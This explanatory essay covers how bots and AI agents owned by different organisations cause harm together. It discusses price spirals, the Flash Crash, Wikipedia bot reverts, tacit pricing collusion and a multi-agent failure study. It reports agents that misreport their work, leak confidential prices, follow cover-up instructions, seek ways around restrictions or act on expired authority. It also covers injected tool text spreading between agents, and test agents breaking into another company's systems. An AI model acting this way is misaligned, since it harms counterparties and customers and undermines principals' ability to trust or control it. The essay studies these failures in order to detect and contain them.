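# Misbehaving bots across separately owned networks: how they cause harm, and how it can be detected and contained

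## What changes when bots act across networks with different owners?

A bot is a program that acts on networked systems without a person approving each step. Search-engine crawlers, trading programs and the scripts that reprice goods in online shops are all bots, and most follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An AI agent is a bot in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Both kinds of bot routinely act on systems that other people own. A crawler reads other people's websites, and a trading program sends orders to an exchange where many other firms' programs trade. If a bot misbehaves, the organisation that runs it, the one that is harmed and the one that could have noticed may all be different, and each may see only part of what happened. Research on the problem is young, and Schroeder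 de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, found it scattered across AI security, game theory, the study of complex systems and several other fields.

### One purchase and its parties

Suppose a company delegates buying new servers to an AI agent. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent's operator is whoever runs it and can switch it off. This is often the company itself, but it might be a software firm that hires out purchasing agents. The agent's language model may come from another firm.

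A supplier uses a sales agent to handle its side of the deal. The sales agent is the purchasing agent's counterparty, meaning an agent or system on the other side of an exchange that answers to someone else. A payment service moves the money. To compare products, the purchasing agent connects to a tool it finds in a public tool directory, an open online list of services for agents. An ownership boundary separates the company from the sales agent, the payment service and the tool. This boundary is the point where one organisation's authority, and usually its view of events, ends and another's begins.

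*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, breaks the agent's own work into a cycle of planning, acting and observing. Given the company's instruction to buy servers for no more than $20,000, the model plans a next step, such as asking the supplier for a quote. The model only generates output, so surrounding software, called the harness, sends the message to the sales agent. When the reply arrives, the harness feeds it back to the model, which uses the quote to plan again. If the price is too high, the model might next look for a comparison tool in the directory and then make a counter-offer. The company can also insert a checkpoint in the harness, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment.

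On every pass, material from another organisation's system helps determine what the company's agent does next. An ordinary script would read the price field of a quote and ignore the rest. An agent reads the whole text, which lets it handle an unusual offer but also gives outsiders more influence over what it does. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Schroeder de Witt's definition of a multi-agent system includes agents that interact only by changing a shared environment. For example, two rival buyers' agents that never communicate can still affect each other through the supplier's stock and prices.

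### What each boundary takes away

If a bad order stays within the company, staff can read the agent's log, switch the agent off, cancel the order and apply the company's purchasing rules. Each of these remedies becomes less effective once another organisation is involved, and some are no longer available.

The company can no longer see half of the exchange. Its log records that the sales agent promised delivery by Friday, but not how that agent arrived at the date or whether it has promised the same stock to five other buyers. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. A company cannot inspect how its counterparty has designed or configured an agent, and each organisation's logs and monitoring stay on its own side unless someone builds the means to join them up. More testing of its own agent does not make up for this. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents*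 (2026) describes a trial on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The researchers concluded that an individual agent's reliability does not predict how a network behaves, and that information could pass through chains of unaware agents until its source was hard to trace from any single agent's position. Microsoft ran that whole platform, whereas no party to the server purchase runs all the systems involved.

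The company also loses the authority to stop the other side's bot. If the supplier's sales agent malfunctions and sends the same offer a thousand times, the company can block the messages or telephone the supplier, but it cannot switch the agent off, and other buyers keep receiving the offers. Similarly, the company can disconnect from a faulty tool in the public directory, but the other agents that use the tool will continue to do so.

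Actions are also harder to undo when they involve another owner's network. Reid and colleagues give an example similar to the server purchase. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 in a negotiation that runs over several days. Partway through, the buyer realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own access-control system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. For an internal order this would be a nuisance, but here the supplier may already have set aside or shipped the stock. The buyer then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, which is slow because it relies on people and lawyers. Disclosing data is even harder to undo. Once the agent has sent a confidential specification to the supplier, the company cannot take it back or control what the supplier's agent does with it.

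The parties may also lack shared rules, including rules about what words mean. One party may take "delivery" to mean when the servers leave the warehouse, and another when they reach the loading dock. A standard form does not fully solve this. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different practical meaning on each side. Each agent then acts correctly on its own reading, so neither log contains an error.

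Firms have never been able to read a supplier's files or dismiss its staff, which is why they rely on contracts, audits and courts. A sceptic could therefore say that bots pose no new problem. Reid and colleagues accept much of this, since narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers all carry over from managing people. But they argue that agents differ from employees in three ways. A failure can spread through several organisations before any person intervenes. The same flaw can recur in every copy of an agent, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes. And the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter the agent itself, although it may still deter the organisation behind it. Their argument seems right, and it suggests that the old remedies fail mainly because they are too slow, at least where a contract already exists.

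### Who can act: three tiers

How much of this an organisation can remedy depends on the governance it shares with the other network's owner. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The tiers do not measure how often each kind of failure happens.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the company runs a second agent to check the purchasing agent's orders against the budget, both agents belong to this tier, and the company can inspect, change or stop either one on its own authority.

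Federated governance covers several organisations that share rules, either by mutual agreement or because a go-between such as a marketplace sets the terms. For example, a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a common framework. If the company and the supplier trade on a marketplace, each still governs only its own agent. The marketplace, unlike either of them, can define "delivery", impose a cooling-off period before a sale becomes final, watch for patterns across all the traders and suspend a misbehaving agent. The participants can also agree in their contract who pays for what and who settles disputes.

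Open environments, such as the public tool directory, have no common authority. A company can still restrict its own agent, cap the agent's spending and treat anything from outside as untrusted. Whoever maintains the directory could vet tools and remove bad ones, but nobody can require them to. Wider measures depend on many organisations voluntarily adopting the same standards and paying for the infrastructure behind them. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement polycentric governance and describe it as largely immature.

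A single purchase can pass through all three tiers in a few minutes, and some parties are hard to place in one tier. Reid and colleagues list card payments by agents among their open-environment cases, yet a payment service sets terms for the parties to a payment, much as a marketplace does for its traders. An organisation can also enter a tier without deciding to, although Reid and colleagues hold that entry depends on its choice of where to deploy. In one of their own examples, a firm builds a customer-service agent for human customers, a customer sends an AI agent instead, and the firm is now dealing with a system it does not govern.

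### How far agents of different owners already meet

The server purchase, with an agent on each side, was still slightly ahead of practice in 2026. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups around mid-year, they found mostly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The closest case to the server purchase is Walmart's use of agents from a company called Pactum, which negotiate within set limits with people representing the suppliers.

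Payment systems for AI agents have developed faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to complete purchases, started in Australia in January 2026. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched *Agent Pay for Machines*, a version for agents that buy from and transact with each other. A business approves a spending limit, its agent buys services within that limit, and the sellers submit the transactions for settlement. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services this way and merchants had a means to identify the business behind an agent. Visa's programme to prepare merchants and payment firms for purchases by agents has more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

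These announcements come from companies with a commercial interest, and the volumes are small. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive told investors the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant, though rising every week. More than half of shoppers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026).

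Personal agents may bring the change sooner than corporate purchasing, because consumers don't need approval from a compliance department. OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agents that carry out broad requests for their users, both appeared in early 2026, and Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, that September. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Shared protocols make these interactions easier. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) point to Agent2Agent, a Google standard that lets agents from different vendors find and communicate with each other, and to the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data.

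Some entries in public directories already come from agents. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents registered themselves in two such directories so that outside agents could find them. Reid and colleagues also cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of Model Context Protocol tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A purchasing agent that picks a comparison tool from a public list may well be picking one that another agent wrote.

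Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Agents for 69 employees struck 186 deals, worth over $4,000 in total, with no human taking part in the negotiations. The experiment shows that agents can negotiate deals on their own, but it did not test whether they can do so across networks with different owners, because everyone involved worked for one company and the agents used that company's messaging system.

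### Four sources of harm

"Misbehaving" describes a bot's conduct and its effects, without implying malice. Reid and colleagues similarly use words like "negotiate" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour, without claiming human-like intent. Komaitis and Chowdhury locate the main risk in people who give increasingly capable systems increasingly consequential permissions. People can use bots maliciously, but a bot can also misbehave while its operator is happy with it, so the operator's satisfaction is a poor test of the bot's conduct. For example, if several sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices, the sellers gain and their customers pay more.

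Four sources of harm need separating. They overlap in practice, but they call for different remedies.

Bots that each work as designed can together cause problems that an engineer would not find by examining any one of them. Suppose hundreds of purchasing agents watch the same few suppliers. When one supplier lowers its price, they all switch to it at once. Its pricing bot responds to the surge in demand by raising the price, and the agents all move to the next supplier, where the same thing happens.

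Failed dealings happen between particular agents with different owners. The purchasing agent and the sales agent may define "delivery" differently, or the sales agent may claim stock that the supplier does not have. The two owners can at least identify and examine the exchange if they combine their records.

Harmful instructions can spread between networks with different owners. The comparison tool from the public directory returns its results with a line of text that the purchasing agent wrongly treats as a command. The agent then repeats that line in its next message to the sales agent. The instruction has now reached the supplier's systems, although the supplier has never used the tool and may not know it exists.

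Finally, an agent may act beyond its authority. The purchase above the lowered spending limit is a mild case, caused by a badly timed check. A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

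## How do bots that each work as designed cause harm together?

The purchasing agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier form a feedback loop, in which each bot's output becomes another's input and the effect grows or repeats. Two bots can form such a loop, as when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology book above $23 million on Amazon in April 2011. Both prices were public, so an outsider could work out the rule each program followed.

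### A $23 million book about flies

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen writes that a member of his laboratory went to buy another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* and found 15 used copies on Amazon from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were both established businesses with thousands of recent ratings. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that each day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

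Each rule makes commercial sense. Undercutting by a fraction of a percent made profnath's copy the cheapest new one. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook's higher price is that it did not own the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it charged enough above the competing price to cover the purchase and relied on its better ratings to win the sale. This is his inference from the prices.

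Together, the two rules raise both prices every round. If bordeebook's price is *p*, profnath's becomes 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.268*p*. Each round adds roughly 27%. From a starting price of $100, the 38th round reaches about $840,000 and the 39th passes $1 million. At one round a day, that takes less than six weeks. Eisen's figures fit the rule closely. He recorded a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds of the same multiplication give a result within $50 of the peak he reported for 18 April, $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had stepped in. Bordeebook's program kept applying its rule and moved to $134.97.

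The same reasoning works for any two multipliers. If one bot sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other at *b* times the first's, then after *n* rounds the price is the starting price times (*ab*)ⁿ. When *ab* is above 1, the price grows without limit. When it is 1, the price stays the same, and when it is below 1, the price shrinks until it reaches whatever minimum a seller has set. If the rules also add a fixed sum *c* in each round, such as a handling charge, the price settles at *c*/(1 − *ab*) as long as *ab* is below 1. With *ab* at 0.9 and a $5 charge, the price settles at $50. In a longer chain of bots, each reacting to the one before, the product of all the multipliers determines whether the price grows.

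Nobody can predict the outcome from one program's multiplier alone. Bordeebook's program would have stopped at 27% above the other seller's price if that price had been fixed. If the other seller had undercut it by 22% instead of 0.17%, both prices would have slowly fallen. An engineer who tested the program on a list of fixed prices would have found nothing wrong. A maximum price in either program would have ended the spiral, and Eisen blames the lack of such a sanity check.

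The harm in this case was slight, since hardly anyone would pay millions for the book. A smaller multiplier per round might do more damage because the price would look less absurd. At 1.01, a price rises by only 1% a round but doubles in 70 rounds. Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had happened to find the only example.

### The Flash Crash

A much faster loop occurred on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what traders came to call the Flash Crash. The staffs of two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated it and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their summary.

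On 6 May, investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously sold as many contracts over more than five hours, using manual trading and programs that factored in price and time.

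High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and keep only small holdings, probably bought the first batch. They soon resold much of it to reduce their holdings. This raised trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. Meanwhile, real demand was disappearing. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Prices fell 1.7% in those few seconds.

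The growth condition from the book case shows how such a loop could keep growing. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute. For each contract it sells in one minute, the program then sells 0.09*m* contracts in the next, so its sales keep growing if *m* is above about 11. This is a simplification, because other people's trading also adds to volume, and the regulators' summary has no estimate of *m*. But it shows why the 9% limit was a weaker safeguard than it looked, since the program's own sales helped create the trading volume that the limit was based on.

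At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused the market for five seconds. Duffy (2010), in testimony for the exchange, said that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise. The mutual fund's program, which regulators placed at the start of the sequence, was still selling at 2:51 as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it. Interrupting the trading between bots may have been enough, although a single event cannot show whether prices would have recovered anyway.

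In individual shares, pauses had the opposite effect. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for bad data or unexpected losses. Each stop protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left, and orders to sell at the market price met placeholder quotes as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later agreed with the industry's regulator to cancel them. The exchange's pause had given buyers time to return by stopping everyone at once, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Regulators soon added a circuit breaker that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes after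 its price moved 10%.

### Who or what caused the crash?

Soon after the regulators published their explanation, Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted it. Analysts proposed other causes, including currency movements and a large purchase of options.

In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When few contracts remained at the best price, these traders' programs took them ahead of slower participants, which sped up the price movement. This had little lasting effect in a calm market, but in a falling one it pushed the price further down, and the programs then traded faster still. The paper supports the regulators' account but doesn't independently confirm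 it, because the regulators based their description of the trigger partly on an early version of the paper.

In 2015, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included spoofing (placing orders he intended to cancel) shortly before the crash. If his orders contributed to the crash, at least one program involved was meant to deceive, which makes the crash a weaker example of harmless bots causing harm together. The charges do not establish how much of the fall he caused. The competing explanations mostly differ on what started the fall, and they do not change the account of how the selling program reacted to trading volume.

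### Bots that undo each other's edits

Volunteers run thousands of bots on Wikipedia that repair links, remove vandalism and do other chores. The site keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers can study how the bots interact without knowing their code. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) looked for conflict in this record by counting reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of a page. They covered 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years.

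Over the study period, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average was 24 for German bots and 185 for Portuguese ones. Some exchanges lasted for years, which the researchers thought was probably because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. But bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. The gap between German and Portuguese bots also disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much each group edited.

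Geiger and Halfaker (2017), two long-standing Wikipedia contributors, disputed the word "fight" as a description of bots reverting each other's edits. Their paper, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argued that nearly all of these reverts were routine maintenance. One of their examples is the page "Japan-United States relations", which only redirects readers to the main article. In February 2009 a person changed the spacing of the dash in the main article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect to match. Seven months later another person changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert of Xqbot's, but both bots were doing the same job with the same code, and any disagreement was between the two people.

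Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven languages up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were on encyclopedia articles. In about 94% of the article cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. They sorted the reverts by the short descriptions that bots leave with each edit and checked samples by hand. They estimated that genuine conflict accounted for at most 4% of article reverts, and probably about 0.5%.

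Geiger and Halfaker's argument is persuasive, with two reservations. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and one still did, although they published their data and code for others to check. Their data also include a huge clean-up in 2013, after Wikipedia moved its links between languages into a central database. The clean-up falls outside the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, and it raises the share of harmless reverts. A difference in method also explains some of the disagreement. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole site, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same page. Two bots that both repair forwarding pages can revert each other on hundreds of pages without going back and forth on any of them.

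Some Wikipedia bots did repeatedly undo each other's work, even though their owners had no disagreement. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete part of a reference when it should have added a link to an archived copy. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II removed it again. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on one article and 396 in total across 15 pages. CyberBot II labelled its deletions as rescued sources throughout. In another case, neither bot had a bug. Mathbot wrote links in a long form every day, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. This went on from 2010 to 2012 before anyone noticed. In both cases, the developer responsible fixed the problem after hearing of it.

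Repeated reverts therefore don't prove that bots are in conflict. A monitor that only counted reverts would have raised its strongest alarm in March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Addbot was removing links that the new database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's volunteers had approved the task in advance. Quick, repeated reverts on the same page are better evidence of conflict, but someone still has to find out what each owner wanted. A bot's own description of its work may not make this clear, as CyberBot II's labels show.

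### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' bots can also harm buyers by not undercutting each other. If two pricing programs each set their price by multiplying the other's, and both undercut, the product of their multipliers is below 1 and prices fall towards cost. When sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, it is called tacit collusion.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same computer part, which costs them $10, and 100 buyers a day will pay up to $20 for it. If both charge $20, each sells to half the buyers and makes $500 a day in profit. A supplier that drops its price to $19 gets every buyer and makes $900 that day. If its rival then cuts its price to $10 permanently, neither makes a profit after that. Keeping the price at $20 would earn each supplier $1,000 over two days, so a supplier that values future profit has a reason not to undercut.

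Economists express this patience as a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Keeping the price high is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ), which is more than a single gain of $900 if δ is above 4/9. If the undercut is only a cent, the threshold is close to 1/2. With *n* sellers sharing the market, it rises to 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten sellers, because each gives up more of the market by sharing it. Laboratory experiments with people also found high prices harder to sustain with more firms, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are also harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut.

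None of this requires a program to understand the argument. In the classic 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, the sellers used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, tries different prices and adjusts its estimates based on the results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the simulation's finding that such programs, when they competed on price repeatedly, could learn to charge more than the competitive price even though nobody had designed them to collude. Later simulations showed that the result depends on how much the programs experiment, how the market works and whether both sellers use the same program.

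A field study of German petrol stations, summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, suggests that this effect also occurs in real markets. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software simply helped a station judge demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. This suggests that margins rose because of how the two programs reacted to each other. The evidence is indirect, since stations chose whether and when to adopt, and higher margins alone are not enough to establish what the programs had learned.

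### What changes with language models

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) studies language models acting as sellers. In its main test, two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. This kind of harm should be rare in such a market, because competition should drive the price down to about cost. The researchers scored prices from 0 (at cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

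They first ran seven ordinary learning programs against one another and against copies of themselves, ten times for each pairing. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended with prices near cost. Two of the three exceptions involved UCB, a program that favours prices that have earned well or that it has seldom tried. Two copies of UCB stayed at 0.93, close to the maximum, while UCB against a program called PPO ended at 0.25. UCB learned only from its own profits in these runs and did not use the rival's price, so the copies cannot have been punishing each other for undercutting, as the two suppliers do in the example. Programs that learn in the same way may instead drift into high prices together.

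The language models' results depended heavily on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one arrangement, the model received the recent history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices well above the competitive level. In another, the model received only a summary of its own profits and its earlier notes, and every 25 rounds it updated a plan that gave a probability for each possible price. Ordinary software used these probabilities to pick prices until the next update. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. The arrangements differ in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference matters most. The second is also much cheaper to run because it calls the model less often, so a seller might choose it to save money without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

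Mixed pairs of agents could behave differently. In one pair, the first agent kept its price high and the second learned to sell just below it. The first agent sometimes cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that an auditor cannot judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone.

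*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that this research typically studies markets with two sellers and fixed rules. The results are weak evidence about a marketplace with hundreds of different agents, where the 1 − 1/*n* threshold suggests that high prices would be harder to sustain. They are more relevant to places like the German towns with two petrol stations.

### Why testing each bot separately falls short

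Most of the bots in these cases would have passed the tests their owners had reason to run. CyberBot II is an exception, since checking its edits would have exposed the bug. Critics could also fault the mutual fund's program for ignoring price, but it sold the contracts at the chosen rate, as instructed. For the rest, the fault appears only when the bots run together. Bordeebook could have found the price spiral by testing its program against a rival that undercuts slightly, but it would have had to guess the rival's pricing rule because another seller controlled that program. Even a joint test could miss tacit collusion, because the sellers running the test would see healthy profits.

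In the book case, the Flash Crash and the Wikipedia disputes, the bots met on a platform or exchange that recorded what each of them did. Because they shared a platform or exchange, Eisen could reconstruct two private pricing rules from a public web page, and the exchange could stop a market in which more than 250 firms were trading. Bots that deal with each other directly leave no such shared record.

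## What goes wrong when agents working for different owners deal with each other?

Investigators need both owners' records to find out what went wrong between two agents that deal with each other directly. The simplest way to get both is to run the agents in an experiment. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company Salesforce and four universities, examines more than 2,500 recorded experimental runs in which agents acted for different principals.

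### How the experiment worked

Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, with its own documents, tools and credentials. It also had a private brief describing whom it worked for and what that principal wanted. Agents could not open each other's files, but they could find one another in a directory and exchange messages through a central hub. No agent could complete its task alone. In a typical legal task, a lead agent had to write a memo, and specialist agents held some of the documents it needed.

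The 488 scenarios fall into eight families. In four of them the principals want the same outcome: legal work (224 scenarios), customer records (48), risk management (19) and a company data team that new agents keep joining (83). Agents in software engineering (46) and security incidents (10) share a task but have partly conflicting interests. Commerce (32) and contract negotiation (26) set buyers against sellers. More than three-quarters of the scenarios are therefore cooperative, and many of the failures happened between agents with no reason to deceive each other.

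The researchers scored the runs by using the containers' logs to establish what each agent had done, marking the finished work against tests or a list of requirements, and reviewing the agents' messages for misconduct such as revealing secrets or making false claims. The logs matter because an agent that says it cannot get a document may be right, mistaken or lying, and its message looks the same in each case.

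To classify the failures, the researchers first used software to tag events such as filing a result before a reply arrived. They then grouped similar behaviours until the groups stopped changing, and checked the important cases against the logs. They identified 20 failure modes in four categories.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; contacting it only when the task's wording points to it; wrongly concluding that one lacks a capability; getting an answer but not using it; changing a limit or condition when passing work on |
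| Grounding and consistency | Asking another agent about one's own material; filing before a reply arrives; declaring a document unavailable without asking for it; filing records that contradict the other party's; leaving actions that nobody can trace to the original permission |
| Verification | Not rechecking a claim; treating a report of evidence as the evidence; noticing a contradiction but not acting on it; holding all the facts but not drawing the conclusion |
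| Conduct and fidelity | Claiming work one has not done; revealing private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding against the rules; looking for a way around a restriction; acting on authority that is not currently valid |

Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the results show which failures occur, not how common they are in real use. Much of the tagging was automated and may have missed some failures. The effects of model and harness are hard to separate because every Claude model ran in Anthropic's own harness. In some scenarios, an agent had private instructions to cover something up. Its deception there is evidence that agents will follow such instructions, but not that they deceive unprompted.

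### Agents that do not ask

In one legal task, the lead agent had to prepare a notice about preserving documents for a lawsuit. It contacted none of the four specialist agents in the directory, saying they had "no role in this deliverable", and its work still scored 0.75 out of 1. Another lead agent was reviewing the fee letter for a loan and noticed that the lender's commitment letter was missing. It reported the letter as unavailable and wrote its draft without it, although an agent in the directory had the letter and the lead could have asked for it in one message.

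Whether a lead agent contacted other agents depended mostly on how the researchers worded the task. The lead tended to write to them if the assignment named the documents they held, but often wrote to nobody if it didn't mention that documents were missing. Shekkizhar and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, that agents contact others only when the task explicitly directs them to. But in one of their transcripts, a lead agent that should have had eight source documents found only four and, without a hint, asked another agent for the rest.

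In the server purchase, the company's instruction therefore matters more than the supplier's directory entry. A purchasing agent told to confirm the warranty with the supplier's legal agent would probably do so. If told only to buy suitable servers, it may never contact the legal agent, even though the directory lists it.

Consulting another agent did not always help. In a customer-records task, a coordinating agent asked a legal agent whether the company had approved a discount. The legal agent replied that it had, on the conditions that price protection last at most 12 months and that increases at renewal be capped at 7%. The coordinator never passed this answer on to the agent that kept the customer's record, so the record lacked the conditions.

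In larger teams, the lead agent also filed its work more often before everyone had replied. In one antitrust task, the specialist with the key expert report was waiting for another agent. Before the specialist finished its assessment, the lead stopped waiting and filed the memo, which scored 0.95.

### Claims that nobody checks

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim by returning to a source, for example by fetching a document again or repeating a query. Agents compared claims with records they already had, and they sometimes repeated a calculation.

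This let simple mistakes spread. One team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of its agents could reach the web. After its browsing tool failed twice, that agent told the others it had no web access, although another of its tools would have worked. The team scored zero. In another run, an agent with the same access found the result without trouble.

The researchers conclude that, without built-in checks, a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member. But it can be slightly less reliable than that. Suppose a purchase depends on claims from three agents, two of which are right 99% of the time and one 80%. If their errors are independent and nobody checks the claims, all three are right about 78% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80).

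Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often failed to act on it. In a commerce scenario, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by a deadline. The merchant's agent, which the researchers had given a "covering" role, claimed that only two were left and that the rest depended on a restock in 18 days. The warehouse actually had 40. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping board listed the same tents for dispatch from that warehouse, and asked for the real stock figure. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopper's agent bought nothing. This decision made some sense, since the shopper's agent could not force the merchant to sell, but the researchers count it as a failure because an order on the shopper's terms was possible.

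A platform's agent made a clearer error in an escrow dispute. It was holding $428 while a buyer and a seller disagreed about a delivery and gave different tracking numbers. In that case, the platform's policy blocked payment to the seller and allowed a refund only if the postcode on the seller's shipment differed from the one on the order. The seller's agent claimed that the postcodes matched, although its own filed record had a New York postcode and the order had a San Francisco one. The platform's agent accepted the claim and kept holding the money. If it had relied on the shipping record instead, the policy would have led to a refund.

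### Good results from bad conduct

Agents for a vendor and its client negotiated compensation for service failures. They agreed on a $24,000 credit and filed matching records, which passed all ten checks on the result. But the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of one incident to argue against paying for it. Only the separate review of the messages detected this.

A lease negotiation received a perfect score despite a more obvious leak. After the two sides had agreed, the seller's agent sent a confirmation that included its principal's reservation price of $350,000, the lowest amount the principal would accept. The agent's brief prohibited disclosing the price, and the confirmation did not need to include it. The disclosure came too late to affect that deal, but it would give the buyer an advantage in the next one.

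Outcome scores miss such failures because they measure the finished work. In the legal tasks, this was mostly the lead agent's document, and longer documents tended to score higher. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. In contract negotiations, matching records also did not prove that a deal was good. Of 175 valid agreements, 73 could have had different terms that made one side better off without hurting the other.

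A single score for the whole system also doesn't show whether an agent served its own principal. Withholding information, for example, is loyal when a negotiator keeps its client's reservation price secret, but a failure when a compliance agent hides evidence it should report. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore argue for judging each agent separately, against its principal's instructions and the rules of the exchange.

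### A spending limit that changed during the negotiation

In the server purchase above the lowered spending limit, the agent acts on authority that is no longer valid. Reid and colleagues call the result an unsanctioned transaction, a deal that an agent makes without its principal's authorisation. Their example is hypothetical and gives no final price, so suppose it is $15,000.

After the company lowers the purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, nothing prompts the agent to check the limit again. It therefore compares the $15,000 price with the old limit and accepts.

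The supplier's agent has no reason to suspect a problem, because its counterparty had authority at the start and has behaved consistently. So the supplier treats the deal as binding.

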